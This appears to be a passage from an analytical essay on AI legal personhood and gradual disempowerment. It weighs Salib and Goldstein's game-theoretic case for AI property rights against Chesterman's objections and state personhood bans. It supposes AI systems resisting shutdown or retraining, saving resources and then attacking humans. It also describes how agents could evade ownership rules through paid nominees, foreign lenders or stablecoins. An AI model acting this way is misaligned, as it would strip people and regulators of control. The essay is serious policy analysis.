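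Moon and Boudreaux instead measure which groups of decision-makers can settle a question whatever the others want. On a bank's five-person loan committee that decides by majority, any three members can do so. If the bank replaces three members with AI systems, approving a loan still takes three votes, but the AI systems can now supply all of them. If the bank shrinks the committee to one person, that person decides alone. If an AI system chooses which applications the original five people see, the voting stays the same, but the AI gains a great deal of influence.

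In this model, the loss of influence ends when a single minimal group can decide everything. That group could be a set of AI systems or one human dictator, so an evaluator must record its members as well as its size. The evaluator must also check whether formal powers still work. Ana counts as a decision-maker as long as she can dismiss her firm's agents, and one way to test this is to ask her to run the firm without them for a week.

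## Whether AI systems should be allowed to own property

Many proposals for preventing gradual disempowerment would limit what AI systems may hold. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue instead that capable AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, because this would make a violent conflict with humans less likely. Their proposal goes further than the A-corp, which they also worked on. A human owns an A-corp and collects its profits, whereas these AI systems would hold legal title to their property and keep what they earned. The argument aims to protect humans, so it doesn't require AI to be conscious or to deserve rights.

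### Why each side might attack first

Salib and Goldstein discuss future AI systems that have goals people don't share, can predict how people will react, and would have some chance of winning a fight with people. Today's systems don't meet the last condition because people can switch them off.

Under current law, a company owns the AI system it develops. If the system shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. A system that expects this has a reason to resist, and anyone who might help the owner, including the police and the army, becomes a threat to it. Salib and Goldstein count shutting down or retraining a system as a human attack, and anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals as an AI attack.

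They use illustrative payoffs to show where this leads:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| Humans leave AI systems alone | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an aggressive one. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

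Threatening to punish the system would not help, because it already expects humans to switch it off. Protecting it from the worst treatment might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose humans still make the system work for them but have to treat it better, which moves 1,500 of their 5,000 to the system. The system would obey, since fighting would bring it only 1,000, and humans would keep 3,500. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such protection could work. The system would need more than 1,000 to obey, so humans would keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. If they did leave it alone, it would gain by attacking. Humans could also withdraw the protection whenever it became a burden.

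### How trade could make peace worth more

A contract not to attack would be useless, because the loser of a war would have no court to enforce it. Courts can enforce small bargains, though. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from an attack. But a side can attack only once and can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001.

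The system would also need property rights, or someone could confiscate the computing time it had earned. It would need the right to sue people who deliberately damaged it, because otherwise they could threaten it into accepting any terms. Salib and Goldstein would not give the system rights to copy itself, improve its abilities or keep its activities private, since each could let it upset the balance of power or hide that it was changing. They take no firm position on whether AI should vote.

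Even with trade, the best response to an attack is to attack, so peace depends on trust. If future trade is worth 5,500 to each side, a one-in-three chance that the other side will attack makes attacking as attractive as keeping the peace. If trade is worth 10,000, the chance has to reach five in six. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights early, while humans could still take everything an AI system produces. Giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice, which would help to show that humans meant to keep the bargain.

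Some evidence from human conflicts supports the link between trade and peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings may not apply to AI systems, which, unlike people, could copy themselves or become ten times as capable in a year. Heavy trade also did not stop the countries that fought the First World War from going to war with one another. Salib and Goldstein themselves give that war as a possible example of a country attacking because it feared a rival's growing power.

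### The assumptions that carry the result

Both sides must care a great deal about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones, and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each side values every trade a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth

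3 / d.

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, the limit is a discount of about 20% a year, which many people and companies would meet. With one trade a month, the limit is only about 0.7% a year. Past trades don't help, because a real attacker would keep what it had already earned. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month has few trades left, unless its new rights prevent the replacement.

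Power also has to be roughly balanced. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, each side has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40%. If the AI side instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, it could expect about 93% from fighting. Peace would then be possible only if people accepted about 7% or less. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would do nothing if the AI system were certain to win at no cost.

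The AI must also want something that it would do better to buy from people than to provide for itself. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers. Comparative advantage could make this worthwhile even if the system were better at the job, because people don't need AI chips to live, and employing them would leave more chips for finding primes. But if the system is short of energy, people are competing with it for that energy, and it would do better to take theirs and maintain the servers itself.

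Under the model, there is no immediate safety reason to let existing AI systems own property, since people can still control them. The reason to start now would be to build trust with later systems. Salib and Goldstein would wait until AI systems can use the rights to benefit themselves. They compare current systems to children, who can usually cancel contracts because they might agree to foolish ones. A similar rule would have helped Claudius, which sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

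### More wealth and less control

The main obstacle to AI agents building up their own capital is that an owner can take whatever they earn. Property rights would remove that obstacle. Salib and Goldstein describe a scenario in which rights prevent an early conflict that humans might have won, the AI system uses its savings to become far more powerful, and it then attacks when humans have no chance of winning.

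To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. A system could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, or buy weapons or political influence. It might have to record how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its model. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system escape control, so they could be severe even if nobody was harmed.

These duties would be most useful early on, while regulators could still detect violations and the system still needed the money it stood to lose. They would not stop a system from growing rich. A system that obeyed every rule could still buy so much land and energy at market prices that many people could no longer afford either.

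Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would not make conflict more likely, because conflict is practically certain without them. But this depends on the payoffs they chose. If developers learned to build systems that shared human goals, or governments stopped companies from building dangerous ones, conflict would be much less likely without rights, and rights could then add to the danger. Salib and Goldstein accept that a ban on dangerous systems might be wise, but doubt that governments could agree on one and enforce it.

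### Hiding behind an artificial owner

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, is more worried about the people behind the AI. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he argues that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and, for now, none should. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay for an accident. This would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. He cites an article by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant for this point.

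People already use companies this way, but a company is a group of humans, and investigators can usually trace its decisions to some of them. If an AI were a legal person, the engineers who designed it to act independently could disclaim responsibility for what it did.

AI does not need legal personhood to do business. American law already recognises contracts that software makes on someone's behalf, and treats the software's mistakes as the user's. Chesterman would keep these rules and also require developers to make their systems traceable, supervise them and set money aside for the harm they might cause. Under this proposal, AI could act for people in areas such as trading and logistics, but not in its own name.

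This is a good argument against giving personhood to a product with no assets, but a weaker one against Salib and Goldstein's proposal, in which the AI would have assets that a court could seize. A developer could still create a system, give it only $1,000 and leave it liable for a $1 million accident. A law that gave AI systems property rights would therefore also have to keep the developer liable, at least until the system had enough money or insurance to cover the harm.

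Chesterman also warns against the "android fallacy", Neil Richards and William Smart's term for treating a machine as a moral agent because it behaves socially. That objection applies to people who want rights for AI because it seems human, but not to Salib and Goldstein, whose argument relies only on how a system responds to incentives.

### Rights that are hard to take back

Chesterman writes that the circle of legal persons "rarely shrinks". If AI systems owned shops and employed people, cancelling the systems' property rights would cost their staff, suppliers and lenders money, and many of them would vote or lobby against it.

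The best argument Salib and Goldstein can think of against granting AI systems rights too early is that the rights would be hard to cancel. They reply that people would want to cancel them only after something frightening, such as a failed AI takeover, and would then unite quickly. That may be right about a sudden attack, but if AI systems disempowered people gradually, there might never be a single frightening event. People would have to cancel the rights of businesses that had broken no law and that they depended on for wages or tax revenue.

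A cautious legislature would want to grant AI systems property rights that it could easily withdraw if the experiment went badly. But such rights would not reassure an AI system, because it would expect to lose its savings as soon as humans felt safe enough to take them. Rights secure enough to prevent a first strike are also hard to undo. A legislature could compromise by fixing the grounds for withdrawal in advance, such as hiding assets or secretly making copies, and letting a court decide whether they apply.

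### What the state bans cover

The four state bans on AI personhood differ in their wording. The laws in Utah, Idaho and North Dakota stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The *California Law Review* article *Legal Personhood of Potential People* describes what else the Idaho and Utah laws exclude. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) gives the Tennessee definitions.

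| State | Status | What the text covers |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | AI, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | AI |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | AI, land, plants, weather and atmospheric gases, among others |
| Tennessee | Law since 2026 | Excludes AI from "human being", "life" and "natural person" as well as "person" |
| Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin | Bills | Would declare AI non-sentient and bar it from owning property, holding corporate office or marrying |

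Some bills that would deny legal rights to AI were aimed mainly at other things. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes how voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River in November 2024. Three months later, a state representative introduced a bill against such rights that also covered AI and the weather. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all used the same list of 11 excluded categories.

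None of these laws or bills has an expiry date or requires a later review. A legislature can still repeal its own statutes, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in concluding that they close the question permanently. The article suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed.

The bans address Chesterman's concern, because a company cannot shift blame to an AI that the law refuses to recognise as an owner. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, which passed the state's House by 94 votes to 2, gave this as a reason for the bill. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?* argues, however, that the bans add little because the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm.

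### Why a ban can miss a company run by software

A ban on AI personhood has no effect on a company run by software, because the company is already a legal person. Suppose AI agents decide whom a bookkeeping firm in Idaho hires, what it buys and where it keeps its savings. Idaho courts don't have to give the agents any legal status, because the firm signs the contracts and owns the money.

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient" and prohibiting them from obtaining personhood. BeInCrypto reports that it would also stop AI from serving as "any officer, director, or manager". An Ohio company could then not formally appoint an AI manager, which Delaware's draft would allow. But Ana could remain the firm's only director and approve 300 of the agents' decisions every morning without reading them. Ohio would also struggle to apply the rule to a company registered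 in another state, since that state's law usually determines who may manage the company.

To cover such companies, a law would have to regulate what the humans do. It could require a person to review certain decisions, such as buying another company or moving most of the firm's money. Checking that a person had reviewed a decision would be harder than checking that a name appears on a form, and the reviews would take up honest firms' time.

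### The paid nominee

Legislators could instead require every company to have a human owner. An agent could get around this by paying a nominee, who would own the company only on paper.

Suppose an agent whose creator has vanished controls $100,000 and pays a man $300 a month to register as the sole owner of a company. He signs whatever the agent sends him and takes none of the profits. The public register shows a human owner, but the agent has as much control as it would if nobody owned the company. Hoel and Aguirre's demand for a person with genuine control is meant to prevent this. Argentina's draft requires a human director, but that director could likewise just sign whatever the agent sends.

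Making Tom responsible for everything the agent does would help less than it seems. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent, and that a principal is normally liable only for what an agent had authority to do. Tom could say that he did not foresee what the software would do. Legislators could remove that defence, and nominees would then charge more, but a victim would still collect very little if Tom had only $5,000 in savings.

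The arrangement is risky for the agent too. Tom legally owns the company, so if the $100,000 is in its bank account, he can take it, and it is worth nearly 28 years of fees. The agent cannot sue him, because no court recognises it. The agent could keep the money in a wallet instead, but then the company could not easily use it to rent a shop or pay staff through a bank. The agent could also have the company borrow from a foreign company that the agent controls, giving that lender first claim on everything Tom's company owns.

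A government could exploit this distrust by refusing to enforce secret promises to run a company on an AI system's behalf. Tom could then keep the company whatever he had agreed to. Regulators could also check where an owner's investment came from and whether the owner received the profits, since this evidence is harder to fake than a signature. If AI systems gained the right to enforce contracts, as Salib and Goldstein propose, nominees would become much more reliable unless the law excluded these agreements.

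### Registration, records and licences

Human markets rely on institutions that people rarely notice, such as systems for legally identifying people and companies, and AI agents have no equivalent. Hadfield and Koh trace some of these institutions back more than two thousand years. The Qin dynasty in China gave its subjects legal surnames so that it could tax them, and in ancient Athens only registered citizens could own land or go to court to enforce a contract. Today, a company must register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts.

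One option is to register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for it. The other is to let agents become legal persons, who would then need assets in their own name that a court could seize. Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires something like the second, but they leave open how to decide where one AI system ends and another begins. Without an answer, a seller trying to collect a debt could not be sure it was dealing with the system that owed the money.

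Someone would also have to keep records of how agents behave. A permanent blacklist might punish an agent too harshly for breaking a contract by accident, and might push all the business towards a few agents with long, clean histories. But if agents could erase their records, they would face few consequences for cheating. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which participants can manipulate their records. In this model, cooperation always breaks down among those who stay in the market for a very long time, but can sometimes survive among those who stay for a moderate time. This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein, whose argument depends on AI systems expecting to trade for a very long time. Those systems would have to be unable to alter their records.

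Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of licensing agents that work in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure, much like human professionals. An agent might have to pass tests, then do business only on approved platforms where regulators could monitor it. These rules would be useful even if every agent had a human owner.

### A separate economy for agents

Governments could also limit what an agent's money can buy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, considers how separate the markets in which agents trade should be from the human economy. It calls such markets a "sandbox economy", which people might design or let emerge by accident. The boundary between the sandbox and the human economy might let money and shocks pass through easily or block most of them.

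"Virtual Agent Economies" predicts that, without intervention, a very large economy of AI agents will emerge by accident, with almost no boundary between it and the human economy. A crash among agents could then spread to people's savings and jobs. Automated trading is thought to have helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010.

One way to keep agents' trading separate from their users' money is to give agents their own currency. Suppose two people's assistants want the same hotel room for the same week. One assistant gives up the room in exchange for agent currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. If prices in this market collapsed, users might lose some agent currency but not their savings. Better assistants would still win better deals, so a separate currency would not by itself prevent inequality between users.

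Completely separating the agent economy from the human one would be useless, because agents could not sell anything to people. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest regulating the exchange between agent currency and ordinary money, possibly with human oversight. No government or company could maintain this boundary alone, because it depends on what other governments and companies allow.

A partial boundary could also be a compromise on property. An AI system might own credits that buy computing time but not land, shares or political advertising. It would then have something to gain from trade and something to lose by breaking the law, as Salib and Goldstein's argument requires, while humans would still own the assets people depend on. If a system could exchange at most $1,000 of credits a month for ordinary money, withdrawing $100,000 would take more than eight years, which would give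 regulators time to notice.

This would work only if agents had no easier way to hold ordinary money, but stablecoins already give them one. An agent could also offer Tom free computing worth $1,000 if he bought $900 of shares and voted them as the agent wished.
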